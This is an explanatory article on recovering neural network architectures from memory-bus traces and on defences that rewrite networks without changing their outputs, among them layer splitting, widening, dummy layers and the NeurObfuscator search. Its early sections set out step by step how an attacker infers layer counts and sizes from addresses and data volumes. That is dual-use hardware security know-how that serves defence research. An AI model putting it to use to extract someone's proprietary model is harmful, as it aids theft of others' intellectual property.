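# Obfuscating neural network structure against memory-trace analysis

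## What does a memory trace reveal about a neural network?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the object in it, by passing it through a series of layers. The network's architecture is the number, type, size and connections of these layers, and doesn't include the weights, which are the numbers learned in training. A chip that runs a network usually keeps most of the data in separate memory chips. Anyone who can watch the traffic between them can record which addresses the chip reads and writes, how much data moves, and when. This record is called a memory trace. Since 2018 researchers have shown that a memory trace is often enough to reconstruct the architecture, even when the owner encrypts every value. Structural obfuscation defences make the chip run a differently built network with the same output, or run the same network in an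 altered way, so that the observer reconstructs the wrong architecture.

*NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) lists four possible adversaries: the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several users), a malicious application and anyone with physical access to the memory bus. An attacker in any of these positions would generally want the architecture because knowing it makes the network easier to copy and to fool.

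### Layers, filters and external memory

Nearly all the experiments in this field used convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s. The example here is VGG-16, a well-known image classifier. Its input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with three channels, one each for red, green and blue, or 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. An array like this that one layer writes and the next layer reads is called a feature map, and each of its parallel slices is a channel.

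A convolutional layer applies a set of filters to its input. Each filter in VGG-16's first layer is a block of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. The chip multiplies each weight by the corresponding value in a small patch of the image and writes the sum of the products as a single output value. It then shifts the filter along the image and repeats. Each filter produces one output channel, so the layer's 64 filters produce a feature map of 224 × 224 × 64 = 3,211,264 values, about 21 times as many as in the input. The layer has only 64 × 27 = 1,728 weights.

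Two further settings matter for what follows. The stride is the number of positions a filter moves at each step, and the padding is the number of extra values placed around the edge of the input. Weerasena and Mishra (2023), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, give the relation that every convolutional layer obeys. If the input is X values wide, the filter R values wide, the padding P and the stride S, then the output width is

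X′ = (X − R + 2P) / S + 1.

VGG-16's first layer has a padding and a stride of 1, so its output width is (224 − 3 + 2) / 1 + 1 = 224. Pooling layers and activation functions come between the convolutional layers. Pooling layers shrink a feature map by summarizing small patches of it. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, usually come last.

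An accelerator is a chip built to do this arithmetic quickly, with many multipliers and a small on-chip buffer. The conventional design finishes one layer before it starts the next, and it needs external memory because the data that pass between layers are too large to fit on the chip (Alwani, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Fused Layer CNN Accelerators*). Even at one byte per value, the output of VGG-16's first layer takes up more than three megabytes. The traces are readable because the accelerator repeats a regular cycle for each layer. It loads the layer's input and weights, computes the output, writes it to main memory, and loads it again as the input of the next layer.

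### From addresses to architecture

Weizhe Hua, Zhiru Zhang and Edward Suh published the founding attack in 2018. It needs only the address, direction (read or write) and time of each memory access. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) describes its steps.

The attacker first looks for read-after-write dependencies, which are reads from addresses the chip wrote to earlier. While computing a layer, the chip mostly writes the layer's output and seldom reads it back. When the chip starts reading that output, the layer has ended and the next has begun. The attacker counts these transitions to find the number of layers.

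The attacker then sorts the regions of memory by how the chip uses them. Filters stay constant during use, so the chip reads them and never writes to them. A region that the chip wrote to earlier and now reads holds the layer's input, and a region that it is now writing to holds the output. Because the chip stores each array in one continuous block, the block's size gives the number of values in it. The last step is to find dimensions that fit those numbers.

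An attacker can work out the structure of VGG-16's first layer from the sizes of its three memory regions, given that the network takes colour images, that feature maps are square, and how many bytes each value occupies. Excluding the bias terms (one constant per filter), the regions hold 150,528 input values, 1,728 filter weights and 3,211,264 output values. Dividing the input by three channels gives 50,176, which is 224 squared. K filters of width R have R × R × 3 × K weights, so R²K = 576. Eight pairs of whole numbers satisfy this, from R = 1 with K = 576 to R = 24 with K = 1. The output must also divide into K square slices, which leaves only K = 64, 16, 4 and 1. The last three would make the output far wider than the input, which no ordinary convolution does. The layer therefore has 64 filters of width 3, and the size relation gives a stride of 1 and a padding of 1.

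Most layers are more ambiguous. If the accelerator applies pooling before it writes the output, for instance, the attacker sees only the shrunken feature map and has to guess how much of the shrinking came from the filter's stride and how much from the pooling. Execution time rises with the number of multiplications, so the attacker can rule out candidates that imply the wrong number. Hua, Zhang and Suh narrowed AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to 24 possible architectures. These are few enough that an attacker can train each one briefly and discard those with low accuracy, as Liu, Zuzak and colleagues point out in *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. Weerasena and Mishra later fully recovered the structures of AlexNet, VGG-16 and two other networks by also exploiting the way accelerators reuse data internally.

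The 2018 attack also targeted the weights. Some accelerators save space by not storing zeros, and ReLU produces many of them, so the amount of data written depends on how many outputs are above zero. The attacker feeds in crafted inputs and changes one value in small steps until an output switches between zero and non-zero. Each threshold gives an equation that links a weight to its filter's bias, and enough of them give the ratio of every weight to that bias. This stage requires hardware that doesn't store zeros and an attacker who can choose the inputs, neither of which is needed to recover the architecture.

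Shrivastava and Sarangi reduce what leaks to four quantities, and most later attacks and defences fit their scheme.

- Volume is the number of bytes that move to or from external memory. A layer reads every byte of its input, so volume indicates the number of input channels.
- Access count is the number of times the chip reads the same byte. A chip with room for only 16 filters at a time would have to go through the input four times to apply VGG-16's 64, so the count indicates the number of output channels.
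- Write-to-read distance is the amount of data accessed between a write to an address and the later read of it. In VGG-16 some 3.2 million other values pass between the first output of layer one and its use in layer two. The distance grows with the size of the layer.
- Time is the duration of each stretch of activity, which tracks the amount of arithmetic.

Several quantities in a memory trace can reveal the same layer boundary, which makes the defender's work harder. *DNNCloak*, a 2022 defence by Che and Wang, reports about 95 memory accesses per millisecond in convolutional layers and about 32 in pooling layers, so an attacker can find some boundaries from the access rate without using read-after-write dependencies. Each new layer also starts reading filters from a new range of addresses, which reveals the boundary too.

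### Learning to read a noisier trace

The equations above suit a simple accelerator, but the trace from a graphics processor (GPU) is much messier. A software library translates each layer into small programs called kernels, and a typical network becomes a sequence of 65 to 1,500 of them. The library chooses among seven convolution algorithms while the network is running, and caches absorb part of the traffic before it reaches the memory bus. All of this makes even the number of layers hard to determine from the trace.

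Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019) replaced the equations with machine learning in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*. The attack is now known as DeepSniffer, the name under which they published it at a conference in 2020. Their attacker has physical access to one device, sees addresses but no data, and can use what they learn from it against every other device that runs the same network.

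Hu and colleagues prepared their attack before the victim network ran. They generated 8,500 random networks from common building blocks, ran them on an Nvidia K40 GPU, and recorded six features of every kernel: its duration, the volumes of data it read and wrote, the ratio of those two volumes, the ratio of its input to its output, and the distance back to the earlier kernels whose results it used. Because they had built the networks, they knew which layers had produced which kernels.

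With these labelled traces they trained a sequence model, and the choice of model is the main idea of the paper. Taken one at a time, many kernels look alike, and a classifier that used execution features alone misidentified about 30% of them. But designers do not put layers together at random. A convolution often precedes a ReLU, and a fully connected layer seldom follows a convolution directly. Speech recognition has the same problem with unclear sounds, and solves it by asking which words are likely to follow one another. So Hu and colleagues borrowed a speech recognizer's machinery: an LSTM, a network that carries information forward along a sequence, and a decoder that searches for the most probable series of layers. On networks with branching connections, the error of a model without context rose to 0.5, while that of the LSTM stayed near 0.1. (The measure is the layer error rate, defined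 below.)

During the attack, the trained model turns the victim's kernels into a list of layers. The attacker then links two layers wherever one reads an address that the other has written, which also reveals shortcuts between distant layers. Finally, the attacker estimates the sizes, starting with the ReLU layers. Their reads miss the cache more than 98% of the time, so the volume they fetch from memory is nearly the true size of the feature map. The attacker carries these sizes over to the neighbouring layers and solves relations like the one for X′.

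The error rate was low for VGG-16 (0.020) and for ResNet-34, a 34-layer network with shortcuts (0.040), but higher for the large and complex NASNet (0.132). Random noise in the recorded volumes made the results only modestly worse. The attack did not always recover a unique set of dimensions. For ResNet-18 it left several possibilities, all within the same family of networks. Hu and colleagues used Nvidia's profiling tool instead of probing a bus, and a physical attacker would probably get a less clean record.

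### Measuring the attacker's error

Two measures recur throughout the literature on defences. The layer error rate (LER) compares the extracted sequence of layers, L, with the true sequence, L*:

LER = ED(L, L*) / |L*|,

where ED is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, and |L*| is the number of layers in the true sequence. Zero means perfect extraction.

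The LER has no upper limit, so it is not a percentage. Suppose a network has four layers: convolution, pooling, convolution, fully connected. The attacker extracts nine: three convolutions, a pooling layer, four more convolutions and a fully connected layer. All four true layers are there in the right order, but removing the five extra convolutions takes five edits, so the LER is 5/4 = 1.25. An empty list would need only four insertions, for an LER of 1. A defence can therefore produce a high LER even when the attacker's list still contains the true architecture.

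The dimension error rate (DER) applies to a single layer. Li, He and colleagues (2021), in *NeurObfuscator*, a tool that rewrites networks to mislead attacks such as DeepSniffer, define it as

DER = |c − c*| / c* + |j − j*| / j*,

where c and j are the extracted numbers of input and output channels and the starred letters are the true ones. If a layer has 64 input and 128 output channels and the attacker extracts 96 and 112, the DER is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. It is a sum of two relative errors and not their average. An underestimate can add at most 1 to it, while an overestimate can add any amount, so a defence that inflates layers has more to gain on this measure than one that shrinks them. Filter width, stride and padding do not enter into it at all; Li and colleagues left them out because they rarely change.

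### How much the attacker can see

Before any defence is in place, the size of these errors depends on the attacker's access. Li and colleagues distinguish three levels of access, which later tests of their approach rely on. At the lowest level, the attacker learns only how long each operation takes, for example from electromagnetic emissions. At the middle level, the attacker also learns how much data is read from and written to memory, which a probe on the bus could measure. At the highest level, the attacker also has the processor's cache counters, which record how heavily the program uses each cache and how often it finds its data there. An attacker might get these by running a spy program on the same GPU, or by installing an older driver that leaves the profiling interface open.

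For each level, Li and colleagues trained five LSTM predictors of different sizes to recover layer sequences, and random forests (collections of decision trees) to recover channel numbers. They trained one set for small images, the size used in the CIFAR-10 benchmark (ten classes), and another for 224 × 224 pixel images, as in ImageNet (a thousand classes). The table gives the range of error on unprotected networks.

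| What the attacker records | LER, CIFAR-10 size | LER, ImageNet size | DER, CIFAR-10 size | DER, ImageNet size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.077–0.126 | 0.178–0.303 | 0.462–0.467 | 0.159–0.160 |
| Timing and memory traffic | 0.023–0.100 | 0.027–0.044 | 0.059–0.060 | 0.040–0.041 |
| Timing, memory traffic and cache counters | 0.000–0.013 | 0.000–0.004 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

Memory traffic helps the attacker most on the bigger networks, where it cuts the sequence error from between a fifth and a third to a few per cent. On the small networks the gain is uneven, and one of the five predictors did slightly worse with memory traffic than with timing alone. Small feature maps may fit in the cache, so little useful information reaches the bus. With cache counters, the extraction is close to perfect. A defence tested only against timing could therefore look stronger than it is, because an attacker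 limited to timing already makes many mistakes.

These figures favor the attacker in one respect, because Li and colleagues took clean traces from a profiling tool to model the worst case. They also all come from image classifiers. A July 2026 survey by Mohammadi and colleagues still describes transformers, the design behind today's language models, as largely unexplored by side-channel research, although it cites two attacks from 2025 that use processor caches against language models. The survey examines only one attack on memory access patterns in detail, the 2018 attack.

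### Hiding addresses and changing what runs

Encryption offers little protection against memory-trace analysis. It scrambles the values that travel to memory, but the memory chip still needs an unencrypted address and a read or write command, and an observer can still time each access. All the steps described above still work because none of them uses the values. Che and Wang also cite a loss of more than half of overall performance when the chip encrypts everything.

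Oblivious RAM, a cryptographic protocol, can hide the addresses in a memory trace by repeatedly moving data to new places in memory and surrounding each real access with redundant ones. An observer can then no longer tell whether two accesses concern the same item, or see the read-after-write dependencies. The protocol's security proof covers access sequences of equal length, so the total amount of traffic and its timing remain visible unless the designer pads them as well. Hu and colleagues estimated that the protocol could require up to ten times the memory bandwidth and thought it impractical for GPUs, which depend on bandwidth for their speed.

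The alternative is to leave the addresses visible and change what the chip executes. For example, the chip could compute VGG-16's first layer as two smaller layers, each with 32 of the 64 filters, and join the results. The trace would then contain two read-only regions of 864 weights each and two outputs of 1,605,632 values each. All the addresses would be genuine, but an attacker who analysed the trace correctly would recover the architecture of a different network that computes the same function.

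## How can a network be rewritten without changing its output?

Splitting the first layer of VGG-16 in two is an example of a function-preserving change, a rewriting of the network that leaves its output the same for every input. If f is the original network and θ its weights, the defender needs a network g, with a different architecture and weights θ′, such that

f(x; θ) = g(x; θ′) for every input x.

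The rewritten network must give the same output as the original on every image, including those the original gets wrong, so equal accuracy is not enough. On a real chip, the outputs may still differ in the last digits because computers round intermediate results and the rewritten network may add the same numbers in a different order.

The idea comes from attempts to speed up training. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, avoided training each new, larger network from scratch by rewriting a trained network as a larger one that computed the same function, then continuing to train it. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Network Morphism*, added more kinds of function-preserving change and grew VGG-16 into a more accurate 19-layer network within five days. They estimated that training VGG-16 from scratch would take two to three months on a single GPU.

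Architecture search, in which a program tries many designs and keeps the best, soon adopted the method. Each candidate inherits its parent's weights, so a short round of training is enough to judge it. Zhu, An and colleagues (2019) used this method in *EENA* to find a network with a 2.56% error on CIFAR-10 in 0.65 GPU-days. Li and colleagues took most of NeurObfuscator's changes from EENA and added two of their own. Unlike someone growing a network, a defender only wants the extra parts to show up in the memory trace and doesn't need them to learn anything later.

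### Splitting a layer

Write X for a layer's input, W for its filters and W * X for the result of the convolution. The defender can sort the filters into two groups, U and V, and compute

W * X = [U * X, V * X],

where the brackets mean that the two sets of output channels go side by side in one array (concatenation). The result is the same because each filter produces its own channel independently of the others. Splitting needs no new weights. Both groups read the whole of X, though, so the chip may have to fetch it twice.

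The defender can also cut the input. If A and B are the two halves of X's channels, and U and V now hold the slices of every filter that apply to each half, then

W * X = U * A + V * B.

A convolutional layer can be split by input channels. Each filter's output is a sum over all the input channels, so the sum can be computed in two parts. Each part reads only half the input but writes a full-sized map of partial sums, and another operation then has to add the two maps. Li and colleagues introduced this split as an obfuscation, since the search they drew on had split only the output channels.

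The two kinds of split therefore leave different traces. VGG-16's second layer has 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3×3 filters. It reads 3.2 million input values and 36,864 weights and writes 3.2 million output values, about 6.5 million in all. Splitting it by output channels raises this to 9.7 million, provided the two halves write straight into one array. Splitting it by input channels raises it to 19.3 million. These totals assume that the cache holds nothing between operations and that the compiler doesn't merge the addition into one of the halves, so real traffic would often be lower.

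When the defender splits a layer's input, the activation function must come after the partial sums are added. Suppose the two partial sums for one output value are 3 and −2. The original layer applies ReLU to their total and gets 1, but applying ReLU to each part first would give 3 + 0 = 3. The defender must also add the bias only once. With a split by output channels, ReLU can come before or after the concatenation because it treats every value separately.

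### Widening a layer

To widen a layer, the defender adds output channels to it and adjusts the next layer so that the additions have no effect. Chen and colleagues do this by copying. To go from n channels to q, they choose a source g(j) for each new channel j. The first n channels are their own sources, and each further one copies an existing channel at random:

- in the widened layer, filter j is a copy of the original filter g(j);
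- in the next layer, the weights applied to channel j are the original weights for channel g(j), divided by the number of channels that now share that source.

A tiny network is enough to check this. It has two input channels, x₁ and x₂, and filters one pixel wide, so each output pixel depends only on the input pixel at the same position. It computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂), y = 2h₁ + 6h₂.

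For a pixel with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, h₁ is 4 and h₂ is 5, so y = 8 + 30 = 38. The defender adds a channel h₃ that copies h₂, and replaces the weight of 6 on h₂ with a weight of 3 on each copy. The output becomes 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 3h₃ = 8 + 15 + 15 = 38. For a pixel with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, ReLU sets both h₂ and h₃ to zero, and both networks output 18.

The traffic does change. The table counts the bytes for an image of 10 × 10 pixels, at one byte per value.

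| Data moved | Original network | Widened network |
|---|---|---|
| First layer reads its input | 200 | 200 |
| First layer reads its weights | 4 | 6 |
| First layer writes its output | 200 | 300 |
| Second layer reads its input | 200 | 300 |
| Second layer reads its weights | 2 | 3 |
| Second layer writes its output | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 706 | 909 |

Total traffic rises by 29%. An attacker who measures the feature map between the layers finds 300 bytes and infers three channels instead of two, so the DER is 0.5 for both layers.

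Every layer that takes the widened map as input needs the same correction. In networks with shortcuts, this may include a distant layer as well as the next one, and without the correction the distant layer would receive channels it was not built to take. Batch normalization rescales each channel with its own constants, so a copied channel needs the same constants as its source. Chen and colleagues also added a little noise to the copies when they planned to continue training, so that identical channels could learn to differ. A defender omits the noise because it would make the outputs only approximately equal.

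A defender can also widen a layer without copying. Wei and colleagues set to zero either the filter that produces each new channel or the weights that the next layer applies to it. The other set can hold any numbers. Zeroing the next layer's weights is safer, since the contents of the new channel then don't matter. If the defender zeroes the filter instead, the channel contains the activation function's output for zero. For ReLU that is zero, but for the sigmoid, an older activation function, it is 0.5, which can change the network's output.

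*Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (Painter, 2024) avoids zeros by adding identical pairs of channels whose contributions cancel. For example, the tiny network could gain two channels that both compute ReLU(7x₁). The next layer gives them weights of 5 and −5, so they add nothing to y for any input. A shortcut that also uses the widened map needs a matching subtraction. This method could be useful on accelerators that don't store zeros, where a filter full of zeros would take up little memory and hardly make the layer look wider.

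Engineers at Cryptography Research, a security company, described more elaborate ways to compute nothing. Marson, Hamburg and Handschuh (2022), in *Protection Of Neural Networks By Obfuscation Of Neural Network Architecture*, a patent application, propose units that output the same constant y₀ for every input. The next unit gives this constant a weight w₀ and subtracts w₀y₀ from its bias, so its result stays the same. Another of their units applies the function

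ln(eˣ + 1) − x − ln(1 + e⁻ˣ)

to a real value from elsewhere in the network. The expression is zero for every x, but the chip has to work through exponentials and logarithms to find that out. The application claims priority from December 2020. That is before the publication of NeurObfuscator, which Li and colleagues present as the first use of function-preserving changes against side-channel attacks.

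### Padding the filters

A layer can also look larger without any extra channels. The defender surrounds each filter with a ring of zeros, so that a filter of width 3 becomes one of width 5, and puts a matching ring of zeros around the input. All the new weights multiply their inputs by zero, and the old weights still meet the same pixels. The output keeps its size as well. In the relation that links the dimensions of a convolutional layer, the filter width R grows by 2 and the padding P by 1, and the two changes cancel:

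X′ = (X − (R + 2) + 2(P + 1)) / S + 1 = (X − R + 2P) / S + 1.

In VGG-16's first layer, the number of weights would rise from 1,728 to 4,800. An attacker who repeated the calculation from region sizes would arrive at 64 filters of width 5 with a padding of 2, which is a plausible layer. Unless the chip can skip multiplications by zero, it has to perform 25 multiplications per input channel for each output value instead of 9. Li and colleagues recommend the change mainly for filters of width 1, which become filters of width 3 with nine times as many weights.

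### Inserting layers

Deepening puts a new layer U after an existing one and gives it weights that pass its input through unchanged. With φ for the activation function, the defender needs

φ(U * φ(W * X)) = φ(W * X).

In a fully connected layer, U is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a convolutional layer of odd filter width k it is

U(a, b, c, d) = 1 if a = b = (k + 1)/2 and c = d, and 0 otherwise,

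where a and b are the row and column within the filter (counted from 1), c is the input channel and d the output channel. Each filter picks out the centre pixel of a single channel and copies it.

Li and colleagues print this formula with the 0 and the 1 swapped. For filters of width 1, their version would replace each channel with the sum of all the others, so a pixel with the values 4, 5 and 1 in its three channels would become 6, 5 and 9. This is evidently a misprint, because the accompanying text calls for a layer that leaves the result unchanged. Zhu and colleagues, the source for the operation, give the correct form. So do *NeuroUnlock* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2022), which describes an attack that exploits how predictable and reversible such changes can be, and *DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023), which describes a defence.

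The identity layer has its own activation function, so the network now applies φ twice. This form of deepening preserves the output only if φ(φ(v)) = φ(v) for every value v. ReLU meets this condition because its first application leaves no negative values for the second to change. The sigmoid does not, and neither does GELU, a smoother alternative to ReLU that many transformers use. GELU turns 1 into about 0.84, then 0.84 into about 0.67. A defender therefore can't assume the condition holds in a network that uses activation functions other than ReLU.

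The simplest way to keep an activation function from changing the output is to leave it out of the inserted layer. Wei and colleagues similarly use an adjustable activation that starts out linear and becomes nonlinear only as training continues. With no activation between the old layer and the new one, the two layers can use any filters that, applied in succession, have the same effect as the original set, so the new layer doesn't have to be an identity. Wei and colleagues wanted this freedom because identity filters are almost entirely zeros and therefore train poorly. It also lets a defender avoid giving either layer weights that obviously mark it as a dummy.

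Batch normalization restricts where the new layer can go. It subtracts a channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and offset. With a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, a channel with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 turns a value of 20 into 2. If the inserted layer repeated the same normalization, it would turn the 2 into −1.6. Li and colleagues therefore insert the layer after the activation and before any batch normalization that follows, so the network normalizes only once. Chen and colleagues, whose inserted layers included batch normalization, set the scale and offset to undo its effect. To do this, they had to run training data through the network to estimate each channel's mean and spread.

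A zero-output layer sits beside the main path instead of on it. All of its weights are zero, and the network adds its result to the feature map it started from:

X + U * X = X + 0 = X.

The chip reads the map, computes a second map full of zeros, and adds the two. In a trace, this resembles the shortcuts that ResNets already have. Zhu and colleagues apply an activation function to the side layer's output before the addition, so the function must map zero to zero. ReLU and GELU do this, but the sigmoid doesn't. A network with GELU can therefore take zero-output layers of this kind, even though it can't take identity layers followed by another GELU. The weights in the side path don't have to be zero. Painter builds the path from several layers with arbitrary weights, and identical channels cancel at the end.

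The smallest change Li and colleagues make is to add an array of zeros to a layer's output, once or several times, without adding a layer. The array has the same shape as the output. The compiler normally merges these additions into the preceding layer (fusion), so their memory accesses appear to belong to that layer and make it look bigger. This depends on how the compiler treats the layer. The additions had no effect on one convolution that the library computed in several stages, because the compiler attached them to a later stage than the one the attacker used to estimate the dimensions.

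### Recent uses for other purposes

Researchers have continued to use these rewritings since 2021, though often against other threats. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) defends against bit-flip attacks, in which an attacker corrupts a few carefully chosen bits of a network's weights in memory. The attacker has to know exactly where those bits are, so the defence inserts identity layers and all-zero channels at random, which moves the weights to different addresses. Yan and colleagues suggest repeating this about every ten minutes. On a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, 30 flipped bits cut accuracy from 85.4% to 11.5% without the defence and to 82.5% with it.

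Their rewriting changed the accuracy of five image classifiers by between −0.02 and +0.01 percentage points, and it added 6.6% to the running time of the ResNet-20. But they excluded side-channel attacks from their work, so the results don't show whether random insertions hide an architecture from someone who watches the memory bus.

Two papers from late 2026 describe ways to protect models on phones and similar devices, where an attacker may get hold of the model file. *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) inserts layers, splits layers and merges unrelated ones to make the original network hard to recover. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026) falsifies the layer dimensions recorded in the file and adds dummy layers whose outputs the real layers don't use.

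Neither measure in the second paper would protect much against memory-trace analysis. The software that runs the model ignores the false dimensions, so the chip moves the same data as before. The dummy layers would produce memory traffic, but an attacker who follows read-after-write dependencies could notice that no real layer reads their results. A zero-output layer avoids this weakness because the network reads its output and adds it in.

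### What each change costs

Li and colleagues timed the changes that add layers on single convolutions of various sizes. The work dates from 2021 and used Nvidia GPUs.

| Change to one convolution | Operations added | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| Split in two by output channels | 1 convolution, 1 concatenation | 21–27% |
| Split in four by output channels | 3 convolutions, 1 concatenation | 38–49% |
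| Deepening with filters of width 1 | 1 convolution | 39–89% |
| Zero-output layer | 1 convolution | 70–130% |

Of the ways to put more layers into a trace, splitting clearly adds the least running time per layer. A split in four adds 13–16% of the original layer's time for each additional convolution, less than half of the lowest figure for deepening. Deepening takes longer partly because an inserted layer always does extra arithmetic, which a split doesn't. But for a layer with filters of width 3 and equal numbers of input and output channels, an identity layer of width 1 increases the multiplications by only a ninth. The rest of the added time probably comes from writing a whole feature map out and reading it back, and from starting another program on the GPU. A zero-output layer with filters as wide as the original's doubles the arithmetic, which fits the measured range of its added time.

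These percentages apply to the altered layer, not the whole network. If a layer accounts for a twentieth of the running time, splitting it in two slows the network by a little over 1%. A defender with a small latency budget can therefore alter only some layers and has to choose which.

For the changes that disguise a layer's size, Li and colleagues measured the attacker's error instead. They took two successive convolutions, the first with 3 input and 64 output channels and the second with 64 and 128, and tested how well a random forest could recover the dimensions of the second. Without obfuscation, the DER was zero. The table shows the best trade-off they found for each of the three changes, all made to the first convolution. For comparison, the right-hand column adds the DER of an attacker who read every dimension of the altered network correctly, which follows from the definition of the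 DER.

| Change to the first convolution | Running time | Measured DER | DER of a perfect reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening by a quarter, from 64 to 80 channels | 1.04× | 1.20 | 0.25 |
| Padding filters from width 3 to width 5 | 1.05× | 0.88 | 0 |
| Adding an array of zeros twice | 1.04× | 0.42 | 0 |

Widening gave the best result relative to its overhead. Filter padding was usually too slow to be practical. The case in the table is an exception, probably because a layer with only three input channels requires little arithmetic to begin with.

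The last two columns differ widely. After widening, the second convolution has 80 input channels, so an attacker who reported 80 would have an error of 16/64, or 0.25. Filter padding and added zeros don't change the number of channels, so an attacker who read the trace perfectly would make no error. Most of the measured DER therefore comes from the random forest, which was trained on ordinary layers and misread the unfamiliar traffic as a different number of channels. An attacker who trained on widened and padded layers might do much better. Such training would help less against the changes that add layers, because even an attacker who read the altered trace perfectly would find more layers than the original network has.

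## Can a search find changes that mislead an attacker at little cost?

A defender with a small latency budget has to decide which layers to change and how, and there are too many combinations to try them all. NeurObfuscator, the 2021 tool by Li and colleagues, can leave a layer whole or split it into two or four parts by input or output channels, which gives five choices. It can also add an identity layer, a zero-output layer, both or neither, so each layer has 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 possible versions. A ten-layer network has 20¹⁰ combinations, or about ten trillion.

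NeurObfuscator looks for a good combination of changes by trial and error. The defender first trains imitation attackers, models that infer a network's structure from traces as DeepSniffer does. The tool then tests altered networks on them and keeps the ones that cause the most errors without exceeding the running time allowed for the network.

### How the search works

The tool runs one search to disguise the sequence of layers and another to disguise their sizes. The sequence search uses splitting, deepening, zero-output layers and selective fusion, which limits how many operations the compiler may merge. The compiler normally merges a convolution with the batch normalization and ReLU that follow it, so the GPU runs all three as one operation. With a limit of zero, the three run separately and the trace contains three operations instead of one. The size search uses widening, filter padding,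 added zeros and changes to the schedule.

Both searches use a genetic algorithm, a method that repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best solutions found so far. For the sequence of layers it works like this:

1. The tool runs the original network and records its running time, T*.
2. It creates 16 random candidates. Each candidate is a set of lists, one for each kind of change, with one entry for each layer of the original network.
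3. It compiles every candidate, runs it on the GPU, and records its running time T and its trace.
4. The imitation attackers read the trace, and the tool computes a reward from their average error.
5. The better half of the candidates become parents. The tool cuts the lists of two parents at a random point and swaps the pieces to make offspring.
6. It adds random noise to the offspring's entries, then rounds and clips the results to permitted values.
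7. It adds the offspring to the pool, discards the half with the lowest rewards and returns to step 3. It stops when the reward levels off, which took about 20 generations in the experiments.

Twenty generations of 16 candidates make 320 trials, so the tool tests a tiny part of the possibilities. The amount of noise in step 6 determines how widely it searches. The noise starts with a standard deviation of 8, which the tool halves every four generations. If the tool stores 1 for adding an identity layer and 0 for not adding one, the noise turns a 0 into a 1 nearly half the time in the first four generations, so the search is close to random. By the seventeenth generation, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the noise turns a 0 into a 1 about one time in six.

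The reward in step 4 combines the attackers' error with the running time:

R = (average LER) / (ε + ((T − (1 + B)T*) / T*)²).

B is the latency budget, and ε is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero. Suppose that B is 0.02, ε is 0.0001, and three candidates all have an LER of 2. The first runs 2% slower than the original network, exactly on budget, and has a reward of 2/0.0001 = 20,000. The second runs 1% slower and has a reward of 2/0.0002 = 10,000. The third runs as fast as the original and has a reward of 2/0.0005 = 4,000. A defender would prefer the third, but the formula lowers the reward as much for being under budget as for being over it by the same amount. The budget isn't a strict limit either. A candidate that runs 3% slower would have a higher reward than the first if its LER were above 4. In practice the search should end up close to the budget, even if a faster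 network would have an equally high LER.

### The imitation attackers

Li and colleagues generated 6,000 random networks for CIFAR-10-sized images and ran them on an Nvidia GTX 1660, then generated another 6,000 for ImageNet-sized images and ran those on an RTX 3090. They trained 15 LSTM predictors for each image size, one for each combination of five LSTM sizes and three levels of access. The predictors were trained on noise-free traces from four fifths of the networks and tested on the rest.

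With cache counters, the predictors made almost no mistakes on unprotected networks. The same layer leaves a different trace on different hardware, so the defender has to train new predictors for each GPU, but only once.

The search used all 15 predictors for the small networks. For the large ones it used only three, all with access to cache counters, because the predictors without them made too many mistakes even on unmodified networks. The tool's best-known result, for ResNet-18, therefore concerns attackers who see more than a memory trace. The errors of these three LSTMs don't show how a predictor trained only on timing and memory traffic would do. An attacker can in principle ignore the counters, so having them can't make the best possible attack worse, but the same isn't guaranteed for a particular trained LSTM.

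The predictors have labels for only four kinds of layer: convolution, fully connected, max pooling and softmax, which turns the final scores into probabilities. Batch normalization and ReLU have no labels because the compiler normally merges them into the layer before. When selective fusion separates them, the predictors receive operations that did not appear on their own in the training data. The predictors can then either omit these operations or mislabel them as one of the four kinds.

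### What the search found

With a budget of 2%, the layer sequence the predictors produced for the altered ResNet-18 was 44 edits away from the true sequence of 18 layers, giving an LER of 44/18 = 2.44. Each figure is an average of three runs of the search. Among the small networks, VGG-11 and VGG-13 had higher LERs than ResNet-20 and ResNet-32. Li and colleagues attribute this to the formula, which divides by the number of layers. Ten false layers add 1.0 to the LER of a ten-layer network but only about 0.3 for a 32-layer network.

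They also ran the search with one kind of change at a time, again at 2%. Splitting and selective fusion each raised the LER more than deepening or zero-output layers did, and all four together raised it most. The time each change adds to a single layer explains most of this. Adding a convolution by splitting takes much less extra time than adding one by deepening or with a zero-output layer. Selective fusion takes even less per added operation, since it adds 14–15% to a layer's running time and produces two more operations, or about 7% for each. Separating a ReLU adds no arithmetic, only another trip to memory and another program to start.

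A larger time budget raised the LER further, but less than proportionally. The tool can change only the layers of the original network, so it can't split the pieces again or put a second identity layer after the first. The search first picks the effective changes that add the least time, so the changes a larger budget allows achieve less per unit of time.

The search over layer sizes showed the same pattern. It used random forests trained on about 50,000 convolution traces instead of the LSTMs, and the DER instead of the LER. The test layer, taken from VGG-19, has 64 input and 128 output channels. The budget here applies to the layer's running time.

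| Budget | Input channels read | Output channels read | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 128 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 177 | 91 | 2.05 |
| 2% | 207 | 93 | 2.51 |
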